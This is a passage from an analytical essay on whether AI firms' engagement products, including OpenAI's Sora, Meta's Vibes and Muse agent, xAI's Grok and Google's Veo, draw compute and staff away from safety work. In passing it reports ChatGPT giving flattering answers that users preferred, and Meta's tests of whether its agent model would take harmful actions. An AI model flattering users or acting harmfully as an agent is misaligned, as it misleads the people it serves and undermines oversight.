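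The start-up wanted to build software and services on the model. It would get enough access to customise Sora substantially, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026), but it was unclear whether OpenAI would hand over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In return, OpenAI would receive a stake in the company. Infobae's *Hollywood sería el próximo destino de Sora* (2026) stressed the next day that the two sides had not reached a deal. If the start-up ran the model on its own chips, OpenAI could profit from Sora without giving up any of the compute it had saved.

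Peebles's career since the closure is a reason to doubt that Sora diverted him from other work at OpenAI. He wanted to build video models, and when the company stopped selling them, he left to build them elsewhere. Without Sora, OpenAI might have lost him to Meta a year earlier. But Sora may have diverted the app's product engineers, some of whom had worked on ChatGPT.

### Prism and the other side quests

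Weil's division had developed Prism, an AI workspace for scientific research. In April, OpenAI moved Prism and its staff to Codex and split OpenAI for Science among its other research teams, as The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop* reported. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the company was folding the science work into the groups that develop models, products and infrastructure. The reorganization was less drastic than closing Prism along with Sora, which would have been a clear case of a drive for focus ending something useful.

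Prism survived, but OpenAI no longer has a science division or an executive to argue for scientific work. It had made a similar change to alignment when it closed Superalignment, and outsiders will find it similarly hard to tell how much scientific work continues. Brockman would probably reply that better general models help science more than a separate division does. He has described a physicist who had been working on a problem for some time, gave it to one of OpenAI's models, and received a solution 12 hours later. Prism also isn't risk-reducing work in itself, since it helps scientists developing dangerous technologies as well as those defending against them.

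The table combines Rumage's inventory and Tech Brew's with the later news about Prism.

| Project | What had happened by late April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sora app | OpenAI closed it |
| Instant Checkout, for buying goods inside ChatGPT | OpenAI closed it and concentrated on helping people find products |
| "Adult mode" for ChatGPT | OpenAI paused it indefinitely |
| Atlas web browser | OpenAI was merging it into the superapp |
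| Prism | OpenAI moved it and its team to Codex |
| ChatGPT Health | It continued |
| Consumer devices | They continued, with about 200 engineers |
| Robotics | It continued, with the Sora researchers |
| TBPN, a technology talk show | OpenAI bought it in April |

Engagement doesn't explain very well which products OpenAI kept. It dropped a video feed and erotica, but within weeks of Simo's speech it bought a talk show that streams for three hours a day. It also carried on with consumer devices and health, so it didn't keep only what would help business customers. A talk show needs almost no AI chips, and Atlas and Prism could become part of products OpenAI was already prioritising. Sora was the most expensive to keep because it needed many chips and its own line of models.

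### Whether safety work gained anything

None of these accounts mentions any of Sora's compute or staff going to alignment, interpretability or other risk-reducing work. Altman and Brockman each explained the closure at length, but neither gave safety as a reason or said that safety work would benefit. At the staff meeting on 24 March, OpenAI announced that Altman would hand over responsibility for safety. According to The Information, this was to give him more time to raise capital and secure data centres.

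Safety teams may still have received some of Sora's chips, even though OpenAI didn't say so. OpenAI might have returned the chips to a common pool, from which safety researchers drew their usual share. That share might have been the roughly 420 chips estimated earlier, too few for an executive to mention in an interview about Sora. A transfer of several thousand would have been more newsworthy, and OpenAI would have had good reason to publicise it after the criticism over Superalignment.

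Suppose someone initially put the chance of a large transfer to safety at 20%, and that OpenAI would have mentioned a large transfer 60% of the time and a small one, or none, 5% of the time. If OpenAI mentioned no transfer, that person should lower the chance of a large one to about 10%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why OpenAI's silence should count against a large transfer while leaving a small one about as plausible as before.

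OpenAI could settle the matter fairly easily by publishing the share of its chips that went to safety groups in February 2026 and again in October, after the API had closed. Jin and Toonkel reported that its researchers can see how chips are divided among groups on an internal dashboard, which is how some of them knew about Sora's allocation. A rise in the safety groups' share would not prove that Sora's chips had caused it, because OpenAI was also adding capacity, but an unchanged or falling share would make it hard to argue that closing Sora had helped.

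The amount of safety work OpenAI needed may also have changed. Axios warned that agents acting on their own would raise untested legal questions, and they raise technical ones too. An agent that can operate a person's computer can do kinds of damage that a video generator can't, so OpenAI has to test and monitor it differently. If OpenAI moved 20,000 chips from video generation to agents and gave safety teams another 400, those teams could have had more compute and still been further behind on the work needed.

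If closing Sora helped safety, it most likely did so by freeing staff time. Much of the work of the 25 people in Sora 2's safety and policy group ended with the app, and some of them could have moved to work on agents or ChatGPT. But their experience was in protecting users and the people whose faces appeared in clips, and few could have moved straight into research on controlling more capable models.

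## Meta: Vibes, the Superintelligence Labs and the contest for chips

OpenAI could close Sora without losing much income. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, depends on engagement because it makes nearly all its money by showing ads to people who use its apps. In September 2025 it launched an AI video feed called Vibes, five days before OpenAI released the Sora app. Just over a year later, it had also trained a language model that rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

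### How engagement pays for Meta's AI

According to Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), advertising brought in $50.1 billion of the company's $51.2 billion in revenue that quarter, or about 98%. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, told investors that revenue depended on Meta's "ability to deliver engaging experiences" and on how well it made money from that engagement.

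AI helps Meta show more ads and charge more for each one. Recommendation systems predict which post or video a person will want to see next, and better predictions keep people in the app longer, so they see more ads. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, credited these systems with a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook that quarter and a 10% rise on Threads. Other models predict which ad a person is likely to act on, and advertisers pay more for ads that work. Meta showed 14% more ads than a year earlier and charged 10% more for each, which together would raise revenue by about 25% (1.14 × 1.10 = 1.254), close to the 26% that Meta reported.

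A year later, Meta (2026) again reported revenue growth of 26%, but this time it had shown 10% more ads and charged 14% more per ad. Growth depended slightly less on the number of ads than it had the year before, and slightly more on how well they worked.

In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's operations generated $32.8 billion in cash, enough to cover about 94% of its $34.9 billion in capital spending, which went mostly to data centres and the machines in them. The company is also creating a class of non-voting shares that it can sell to raise capital, according to The Business Times' *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (2026).

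The defence that engagement pays for AI is therefore much stronger for Meta than for OpenAI. It is also hard to test by the usual method of asking what the company would have done without the product, because without engagement products Meta would have no frontier AI programme to divert resources from. It makes more sense to ask what Meta would have done without a particular addition, such as Vibes or another thousand chips for choosing ads.

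Engagement products also have costs that don't appear in the quarterly accounts until much later. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18.59 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general over teenagers' mental health and social media. Spread evenly over ten years, that is about $1.9 billion a year, or 0.7% of Meta's revenue at its third-quarter rate. A full estimate of g, a product's revenue relative to the cost of its chips, would have to subtract such costs, though they would make little difference for Meta as a whole.

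### Vibes

Vibes began inside Meta AI, the app for the company's chatbot. Users could generate a short clip from a written description or remix someone else's, then post it to the Vibes feed or share it on Instagram and Facebook. Meta worked with Midjourney and Black Forest Labs on the early version while it continued to develop its own image and video models. In the New Statesman article *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, Dorn (2025) asked whether TikTok's format could work when nearly everyone involved was a bot.

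Zuckerberg told investors in October 2025 that people kept coming back to Vibes and that use was growing quickly every week. Li said that media generation in the Meta AI app had increased more than tenfold since the launch. Neither gave the number of users or the volume of media generated, and the tenfold figure presumably included still images as well as Vibes clips.

In February 2026, Meta began testing Vibes as a separate app in Brazil and Mexico. Meta cited "strong early traction" in a statement quoted in Pulse Nigeria's *Meta Gives Its AI‑Generated Video Feature “Vibes” an App of Its Own*. It also claimed, according to El Universal, that Vibes retained users well and that they sent a significant share of the clips to friends in private messages. But eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone ‘Vibes’ App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026) noted that Meta hadn't shared exact usage figures. Meta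 said use of Meta AI had grown steadily since Vibes launched, but people use that app for many other things.

Meta also planned to charge for Vibes. Sada El-Balad's *ميتا تطلق تطبيقا جديدا لفيديوهات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reported that users would get a limited number of free generations and could subscribe for more. Since the February test, Meta doesn't appear to have announced a worldwide launch, a closure or a user count. By October, the newer products Zuckerberg highlighted to investors were a personal agent and a language model.

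Without a count of clips, nobody outside Meta can estimate the cost of Vibes as Forbes did for Sora. But at Forbes's estimate of $1.30 a clip, a million clips a day would cost about $475 million a year, or about 0.3% of the $135–145 billion in capital spending that Meta expected for 2026. Running costs and capital spending are different, but even 10 million clips a day would be a small expense for Meta.

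Vibes could also earn money in a way that Sora couldn't. Zuckerberg told investors that social media had first carried posts from friends and later added posts from professional creators, and that AI-made content would be another huge addition. When someone makes a clip in Vibes and shares it on Instagram, Meta gets more content to run ads alongside. But someone who spends 10 minutes in Vibes may spend 10 fewer minutes watching Reels, the short videos on Instagram and Facebook, which were already bringing in over $50 billion a year. In that case Meta would pay to generate clips and also lose advertising income.

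### The Superintelligence Labs and the price of researchers

Meta reorganised its AI work in the summer of 2025, after its Llama models disappointed developers. It bought a 49% stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data, for about $14 billion and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. Griffin and Wagner's *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* describes the change as a turn towards proprietary models that Meta could charge people to use.

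In August 2025, Wang divided the labs into four groups. Two months later, Meta cut about 600 jobs from three of them.

| Group | Main task | October 2025 layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab, led by Wang | Training frontier models | Spared |
| Products and Applied Research, led by Nat Friedman | Turning models into consumer products | Affected |
| FAIR, led by Rob Fergus | Long-term research | Affected |
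| MSL Infra, led by Aparna Ramani | Building the systems that models train and run on | Affected |

Meta protected the team training its next model, rather than its product group, and kept hiring for that team. This suggests that it was not sacrificing frontier research for consumer products. Researchers doing long-term work lost out, much as OpenAI researchers outside the main language-model projects said they had. Yann LeCun, who founded FAIR, announced in November that he was leaving to start a company.

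Meta had meanwhile made researchers much more expensive. In June 2025, Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that Altman was exaggerating how widely Meta made such offers. Mint's *Meta still has a lot to prove in AI race* also described "nine-figure offers" to top researchers. The Independent's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025) reported Meta's warning that pay would be the second-largest cause of its rising costs in 2026, partly because of its AI hires.

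A researcher paid $100 million over four years would receive $25 million a year. Renting one chip at $2 an hour costs about $17,500 a year, so that annual sum would keep roughly 1,400 chips running continuously. Meta evidently believed that a few researchers could be harder to find than a large number of chips.

These offers mostly moved researchers between frontier developers, so the industry as a whole didn't lose them. But the offers made it more expensive for competitors to keep their staff, as with the raise OpenAI gave Peebles. Universities and nonprofits that study AI safety can't match such salaries, and paying capabilities researchers this much gives safety researchers with similar skills more reason to change fields. That effect could be larger than anything Vibes did, but there are no figures for it, and it came from the race to build frontier models rather than from a video feed.

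Meta's total workforce then shrank by 15%, from over 78,400 people in September 2025 to 66,775 a year later. Globes' *מטא מכה את התחזיות* (2026) cited a Reuters report on an internal plan called Project OT, which included scenarios for replacing up to 60% of the staff in some teams with AI agents. Meta backed away from the plan after investors raised doubts and employees objected, and because the technology wasn't good enough.

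### Who gets the chips

Meta uses its AI chips mainly to rank posts and choose ads, to run consumer products such as Meta AI, and to train new models. It doesn't publish the share that each receives, but its executives have said a good deal about how the three compete for chips.

Zuckerberg told investors in October 2025 that Meta's existing business could "profitably use much more compute than we've been able to throw at it". One of several examples on the call was a new model for choosing ads. It used more compute than its predecessors and, in testing, raised conversions (actions an advertiser wants, such as purchases) on Instagram by more than 2%. If every ad on Meta's apps became 2% more valuable and advertisers paid accordingly, Meta would earn about $1 billion more each quarter.

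An advertising team at Meta can compare two versions of its system and estimate the extra income within weeks. A manager asking for chips to train a frontier model, or to study how to control one, can't offer evidence as persuasive. An alignment team may need years to find out whether its work was useful, and much of the benefit would go to people outside Meta. If executives allocate chips according to measured returns, safety research will tend to lose to advertising whether or not the company has an AI video feed.

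The leaders of Meta's products and its AI lab reportedly disagreed about what the new model should be for. The New York Times reported in December 2025 that Bosworth and Chris Cox, the chief product officer, wanted Wang's team to train the model on Instagram and Facebook data so that it would improve feeds and ads, while Wang argued that Meta should first catch up with OpenAI and Google. The dispute resembles the one between OpenAI's researchers and the executives who wanted more resources for ChatGPT, but neither side at Meta was reported to be arguing for safety.

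The two kinds of work have since become harder to separate. In 2025, Li said Meta would use language models to understand what videos and posts were about. By October 2026, an early Instagram trial had used such models to work out what users liked and raised one measure of conversions by 1%, according to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*. If Meta trains a better language model and uses it to choose ads, some of the training counts as both frontier research and advertising work.

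The advertising business also lets Meta take bigger financial risks with frontier AI. Zuckerberg said in October 2025 that he wanted to build capacity early in case superintelligence arrived within a few years. If it took longer, Meta would use the spare chips for its core business. A developer without that business could go bankrupt if it bought too many chips too soon. Zuckerberg said the worst case for Meta would be slowing construction for a while. Engagement products therefore compete with frontier AI for Meta's chips, but they also make it safer for the company to buy more chips than it is sure to need.

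In a post on 15 September 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that one of the best ways to develop AI safely was to devote the "significant majority of compute" to serving people instead of pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He said Meta had committed to this. ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduced the post. He had made a similar argument the month before, calling for most computing resources to stay directed towards people's goals. *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power* (Sunnetci, 2026) reported that call.

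Zuckerberg reverses the critics' complaint by saying that consumer products keep compute away from research that would make AI more dangerous. This is possible under the simple model in the first section if nearly all research compute goes to making models more capable.

The commitment limits the share of compute that Meta can spend on research, though, not the amount. If a company with a million chips keeps 40% for research, then doubles its fleet and keeps the same split, its research compute rises from 400,000 chips to 800,000. Meta's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 80% higher than a year earlier, so its research compute could be growing quickly even while it keeps the commitment.

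The wording is also vague. Training a model that will later run a consumer agent could count as serving people, and Zuckerberg contrasted serving people with a race to self-improvement, not with research in general. Safety research doesn't clearly belong to either category. If Meta counted it as research, it would have to compete with model training for the smaller part of the fleet. Publishing the split each quarter, with safety listed separately, would make the commitment much easier to check.

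In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg also described how Meta might divide compute among its users. He promised free versions for billions of people and an auction for anyone willing to pay for more, so that capacity goes to whatever people find most valuable. An auction is a sensible way to ration a scarce service, but it reflects only what the bidders want. Someone who would benefit from safer AI in ten years has no reason to bid on a safety researcher's behalf.

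### The Muse models and the outside models behind Vibes

Meta's new models appeared under the name Muse from April 2026, along with an agent of the same name.

| Date in 2026 | Release |
|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark, a language model |
| 7 July | Muse Image and Muse Video |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that anyone can download |
| 8 September | Muse, a personal agent that shops and makes appointments |
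| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, for more demanding work by agents |

Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model", and independent tests support the claim. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*, the research firm Artificial Analysis gave Wonder Full a score of 56 on its index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The base version scored 52. Meta said it had begun rebuilding its AI programme 14 months earlier, so it was running Vibes for almost the entire period in which it caught up.

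Using outside models for Vibes probably helped Meta do this, because the company could launch the feed in September 2025 without first finishing its own video model. Bloomberg reported that month that Meta had agreed to pay Black Forest Labs $140 million over several years, only slightly more than the largest signing bonus Altman had described. At those prices, licensing a model was cheap compared with assigning several of Meta's new researchers to build one.

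The release order also fits this explanation, since Muse Spark came out three months before Muse Video. But Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* shows that the company eventually built what it had been licensing, so using outside models delayed the work for its own researchers more than it spared them from it. Some people must have been working on Muse Video well before July. Meta had also developed video models before it set up the Superintelligence Labs, and the specialists who built them might not have joined the language-model team anyway.

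Licensing saved Meta more research time than compute. It spared Meta the compute needed to train a video model in 2025, but a model still has to run every time a user asks for a clip. Meta used its own chips for this ongoing work if it ran the outside models in its own data centres, or paid for chips indirectly if the outside companies ran them.

The effect on safety depends on what Meta's researchers did with the time Midjourney saved them. The available evidence suggests they worked on Muse Spark and Muse Wonder. If Meta had built its own video model in 2025, it might have reached the frontier a few months later, which someone worried about the pace of AI could reasonably have preferred.

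### A free agent and a dozen apps

The Muse agent uses scarce chips on a scale that Vibes probably never did. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada used the agent in its first six weeks. The Daily Upside's *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result* reported Zuckerberg saying that compute was the biggest constraint on offering it worldwide. Serving a billion people who used it as heavily would take about 100 times as much compute.

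Muse is only partly an engagement product. An agent that books a dentist's appointment in one minute is better than one that takes ten, so time spent would be a poor measure of Muse's success. But Zuckerberg is keeping it free for most people because he wants to build a network of users and businesses first, as he did with Facebook. He plans to make money later from transaction fees, subscriptions and tools for companies.

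Muse earns very little for now. Analysts at Bank of America expected it to use capacity without generating revenue until at least the end of 2027. Deutsche Bank's forecast for 2030 ranged from $2.4 billion to $36 billion, so it is still unclear whether g will exceed 1. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Muse costs more to provide than many earlier products and said Meta would start charging for it sooner than usual, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026).

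OpenAI closed Sora when it ran short of chips, but Meta has so far responded to the shortage by limiting Muse to two countries. Meta can afford to wait because advertising covers the cost. The same income could pay for safety research that earns nothing, so Meta would have a harder time than OpenAI arguing that it can't afford such work.

Meta has also found money for AI by cutting back on Reality Labs, which makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses. The division was on course to lose $18–19 billion in 2026, and Meta forecast that it would lose around $15 billion in 2027 as investment moved to "other priority areas, primarily AI". As with Sora, the company named a commercial priority and didn't mention safety.

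Meta was adding consumer apps while OpenAI was cutting side projects. In July 2026 it launched Pocket, which lets people make small games by telling an AI model what to build and has a social feed of other people's games (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta's new app is basically social media for vibe-coded games and experiences*). Pocket reached the United States in August (Bonk, 2026, *Meta's app for creating generative AI minigames is now available*). *Meta announces 12th new app of 2026* (Hutchinson, 2026), published on 1 December, covers IRL, which lists local concerts, markets and quiz nights.

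Twelve apps in a year probably don't take up many of Meta's chips. IRL mostly gathers event listings that already exist on Facebook and Instagram. An AI model has to write the code for a game in Pocket, but thousands of people can then play it without the model writing it again. The apps do take up engineers' and managers' time, which could be a serious distraction for a company with 15% fewer employees. But Meta hasn't said how many people work on them, and it isn't clear that any of those people would otherwise have worked on frontier models.

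### Safety tests and the delayed agent

In the same September 2026 post, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had delayed shipping Muse "for several months to focus on safety and security". Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) identified the delayed product as the personal agent, which had gone on sale a week before the post. Zuckerberg described the delay as part of Meta's ordinary work and contrasted it with other developers' calls for a general slowdown.

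Meta deserves some credit for holding back a popular product, but Zuckerberg didn't give the original launch date, so outsiders can't measure the delay. The delay may also have been a smaller sacrifice than it seems, because Meta still didn't have enough chips to offer Muse worldwide in October and would have had even fewer in the spring. Some businesses restricted the agent's access over security concerns even after the extra work.

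Meta published more about Muse Wonder. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reported that the model card, a document describing a model and its tests, covered cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the risk of people losing control of AI. Meta couldn't rule out that, without safeguards, the model reached its high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse. Meta rated the risk that remained with safeguards as moderate or lower in all three areas. It announced the models in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) before publishing its full safety report.

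The company also claimed a 0% rate of harmful actions in tests of whether the model would misbehave as an agent, according to SC Media's *Meta releases new AI models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of tests. If Meta ran 300 independent tests and saw no harmful action, the true rate under the same conditions could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. With 3,000 tests, the limit would be 0.1%. Neither limit would apply to situations the testers hadn't thought of.

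Zuckerberg has also changed who approves new models. Reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ* reported that Meta's board would decide whether each model met safety criteria that the board had approved. This gives directors formal power to stop a release. But Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes that elect them, and Meta says the new non-voting shares will ensure that he continues to lead the company.

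Meta doesn't appear to have published how many people work on AI safety or how much compute they receive. Its model card can show that a test took place, but not whether the testers had enough time and chips or how much research Meta does on controlling future models. Outsiders know even less about Meta's safety resources than about OpenAI's, because former OpenAI employees have described how the company treated their requests for compute.

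Zuckerberg argues that consumer products push developers towards safety. People won't want an agent that ignores their instructions, he wrote, so any lab that neglects alignment will fall behind. He added that companies face heavy liability when their models cause harm. If he is right, Muse gives Meta a reason to work on alignment even without a separate safety budget.

The argument works best for failures that users notice. Someone whose agent buys the wrong plane ticket will complain or switch to a competitor. It works less well when users enjoy what harms them, as when ChatGPT's users preferred flattering answers. It also works less well when the victim is somebody else, since a person who wants help making a weapon would prefer an agent without safeguards. Meta's own settlement over teenagers illustrates the limits of both incentives. People kept using the apps during the alleged harm,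 and Meta faced liability only after years of litigation.

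## Three comparisons: xAI, Google and Anthropic

If engagement products weaken a developer's safety work, the companies that depend most on those products should do the least safety work. Comparing xAI, Google and Anthropic provides a rough test, because they sell very different things. Elon Musk's xAI puts its chatbot, Grok, inside the social network X. Google offers AI video to people who post on YouTube and uses related models to simulate the world for robots. Anthropic has no video feed and is best known for its coding tools. Safety work at the three companies roughly follows the pattern critics would predict, but a shortage of chips explains little of the difference between them.

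### xAI and "user active seconds"

Musk founded xAI in 2023. It later bought X, and in February 2026 it became part of his company SpaceX. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation of early 2026 by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, gives the most detailed account of how xAI pursued engagement. It draws on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X. Two people told the reporters that after Musk left his government post in May 2025, he promoted a new metric in meeting after meeting, "user active seconds", which measured the time people spent talking to Grok. OpenAI, by contrast, had claimed that it wasn't trying to maximise the time people spent in Sora's feed.

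xAI also released AI companions, characters that people chat with for company. According to instructions that the Post obtained, one of them, Ani, was to be jealous and possessive of the user. The instructions for another asked for a connection that would leave people "wanting more right now". Anyone can write such instructions in an afternoon, and they use almost no computing power. ChatGPT had become flattering because OpenAI trained it on the answers people preferred, but at xAI somebody put the hook in deliberately.

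xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to two of the Post's sources. Its job was to prevent major harms, such as someone using Grok to build a cyberweapon. OpenAI and other competitors had dozens of people on similar teams. A few senior leaders shared responsibility for product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving. Musk and xAI didn't respond to the Post's questions.

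xAI could easily have afforded a larger team. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus it filed in June 2026, puts research and development in its AI business at $5.06 billion in 2025, up from $1.18 billion the year before. Ten more safety researchers at $1 million a year each would have cost $10 million, or 0.2% of that budget. The budget also covers X, but even a much smaller one could have paid for ten people.

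Other former employees described the same lack of interest in safety. Ha (2026), in *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?*, relayed one person's claim that Musk was "actively" trying to make Grok "more unhinged". *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?* noted that the organisation chart Musk published after a restructuring didn't mention a safety team. A chart can omit a team that exists, and people who have just left a company may judge it harshly. But the chart and their accounts agree, and nothing xAI has published about its staff contradicts them.

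The same article quoted a complaint that xAI was always copying what OpenAI had done a year earlier and took almost no risks in research. *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* (Curry, 2026) reported that half the founding team had left in under three years. If a preoccupation with engagement held back xAI's research as well as its safety work, the overall effect on risk is harder to judge, for the reason Bostrom gives.

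### The misuse of Grok's image tools

In December 2025, xAI built Grok's image-editing tools into X, letting anyone with an account alter photographs. People used them to make sexualised pictures of real women, and sometimes minors, without their consent. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

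Two people told the Post that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images, and that the teams had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. X's filters were also poorly suited to catching newly generated images. They detected illegal images of children mainly by comparing each upload with a database of known ones, which wouldn't include a picture Grok had just made.

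xAI (2025) had a written policy for serious risks. It last updated its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, which covers significant and catastrophic risks from its models, on 30 December, the second day of the period that the nonprofit studied. The framework deals with far more than image editing. Even so, the coincidence is a reason not to take a published policy as evidence of how closely a company is supervising its products.

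Blocking the abuse would probably have reduced xAI's traffic only slightly. The estimated three million sexualised images in 11 days amount to about 270,000 a day. Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, reportedly made about 10 billion images a month in early 2026, or some 330 million a day. If the two estimates are comparable, sexualised images were less than 0.1% of Imagine's output. A filter strict enough to stop them would also have refused some harmless requests.

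California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission all opened investigations. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) reported that French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February, while the US government largely did not intervene. Some American lawmakers, however, demanded that Apple and Google remove Grok and X from their app stores, according to Satter, Wang and Dastin. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, tested Grok and rated its overall risk "Unacceptable" in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026).

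xAI first restricted image generation to paying customers, which critics said amounted to charging for abuse. In January it announced that it would block sexualised images of real people in places where they are illegal. The Post found that people in the United States could still make them in the Grok app after the announcement. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made, and that the company fixed any loophole immediately. xAI also began to recruit more safety staff.

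The scandal didn't hurt Grok's popularity. Daily downloads in the first 19 days of January were 72% higher than in the same part of December. SpaceX reported that subscribers to Grok's own paid plans rose from about 0.9 million at the end of December to 1.9 million at the end of March, although the later figure includes a new "Lite" plan. The publicity and the decision to charge for images may both have attracted subscribers. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* reported that SpaceX did warn investors in its prospectus that features designed to be less reserved, including Imagine's "Spicy" mode, could harm its business.

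### Where xAI's chips go

Imagine also reportedly made more than 2 billion videos a month in early 2026, or about 67 million a day, nearly ten times as many as Sora's users were making in the autumn. Its videos must take much less chip time to generate than Sora's did. If each had taken the 40 minutes that Forbes's analyst assumed for a Sora clip, Imagine would have needed 1.85 million chips running constantly, more than Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. At 90 seconds each, it would have needed about 70,000.

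SpaceX has been adding chips very quickly. Its capital spending on AI rose from $463 million in 2023 to $12.7 billion in 2025. In 2026 it spent $7.7 billion in the first quarter, nearly $16 billion in the second (Morrow, 2026, *SpaceX revenue jumps 92% but stock tumbles as investors weigh AI spending*) and $16.4 billion in the third (Sriram, 2026, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*). The total for those nine months was about $40 billion, over three times as much as in all of 2025.

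Much of this capacity serves other developers. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) attributed the growth in AI revenue to computing leases, Grok and the purchase of Cursor, a coding start-up. According to Sriram, most of the AI business's $7.6 billion in revenue that quarter came from renting computing power to Anthropic, Google and the start-up Reflection AI. If Grok's 1.9 million subscribers paid an average of $30 a month, they would bring in $57 million a month, less than 5% of the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic agreed to pay.

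If SpaceX took chips away from a consumer product, competitors would be the obvious users, because they already pay for its capacity. Suppose SpaceX closed Imagine and rented the 70,000 chips to Anthropic, and Anthropic gave safety research 5% of any additional compute. Safety research at Anthropic would gain 3,500 chips, and the other 66,500 would go to training Claude and serving its users. If xAI kept the chips and gave safety research 1% of them, it would gain 700, though two or three people would have struggled to use even that many.

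xAI is therefore the best example of heavy engagement and weak safety work in the same company, but a poor example of chips moving from one to the other. The safety team was tiny while the research budget quadrupled, and what it lacked most was people. The pursuit of engagement did its clearest damage directly, through what xAI chose to build and the warnings its managers ignored.

### Google's video models

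Google DeepMind, Google's AI research lab, makes Veo, a model that generates video with sound. In May 2025 Google released Flow, a filmmaking tool built around Veo 3, and it worked with the director Darren Aronofsky's studio on short films that mixed generated and live footage. It also began offering its video models to advertisers, so that a shop could turn a product photograph into a video advertisement. In September YouTube added a fast version of Veo 3 to Shorts, its feed of short videos, for people to use for free.

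Shorts already had a very large audience for videos made by people, so Google didn't need to attract viewers to a new app as OpenAI did. A clip that costs a few cents to make can also earn advertising revenue each time someone watches it. Google's position is similar to Meta's in this respect, except that Google already had its own video model.

Google uses closely related research for things that have little to do with entertainment. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) described a world model that generates a scene a person can move around in. Unlike Veo, which produces a finished clip, Genie generates 24 frames a second, each in response to what the user has just done. It could keep a scene consistent for a few minutes, so that a wall someone had painted was still painted when they came back to it. DeepMind used these scenes to test an AI agent that follows instructions in virtual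 worlds. In 2026 Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, built a driving simulator on Genie 3 to rehearse events too rare or dangerous to collect on real roads.

The most direct link between Veo and robots is *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025). A policy is the program that controls how a robot moves. Testing one normally means running a real robot hundreds of times, which is slow and can break things. The team adapted Veo to generate what a robot's cameras would see after its planned movements. The policy used each generated picture to plan the next movement, until it finished the task or failed. The team compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy, and found that the simulator could predict which versions would do better. It also used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour without putting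 anyone at risk.

This is a better case for video research than OpenAI made for Sora. The robotics team started with a model that Google had also built for films and social media feeds, and used it to find dangerous behaviour before it happened. That work arguably reduces risk, although better testing also helps Google sell more capable robots.

Entertainment and science need different things from a video model, though. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Motamed, Culp, Swersky and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, filmed simple physical events, such as objects colliding and liquids spreading. They gave video models the start of each recording and compared the models' continuations with what had really happened. The models did badly, and those that made the most realistic-looking videos weren't the ones that got the physics right. The models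 tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are much better. But if looks and physics can improve separately, a company that trains its model to please viewers may not get a better simulator. Peebles had acknowledged a similar conflict in choosing Sora's training data.

Suppose, for illustration, that training a video model costs $100 million, adapting it for robots costs another $10 million, and a robotics team working alone would have spent $60 million on its own simulator. Sharing the model saves the robotics team $50 million. But if generating clips for a feed costs $500 million a year, the saving is only a tenth of that, and generating those clips doesn't help train robots. The same research can serve both robotics and the feed while developers are training the model, but after that, most of the compute goes to whichever product has the most users.

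Even Google has too few chips for everything it wants to do. It designs its own chips and sells computing power to others, but Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026) cites a reported $30 billion deal for Google to rent capacity from SpaceX. The reported terms were 110,000 Nvidia chips for about $920 million a month, or about $8,400 per chip each month. A Google manager deciding how many free clips to offer on YouTube has to weigh them against other uses that the company is willing to pay that much for.

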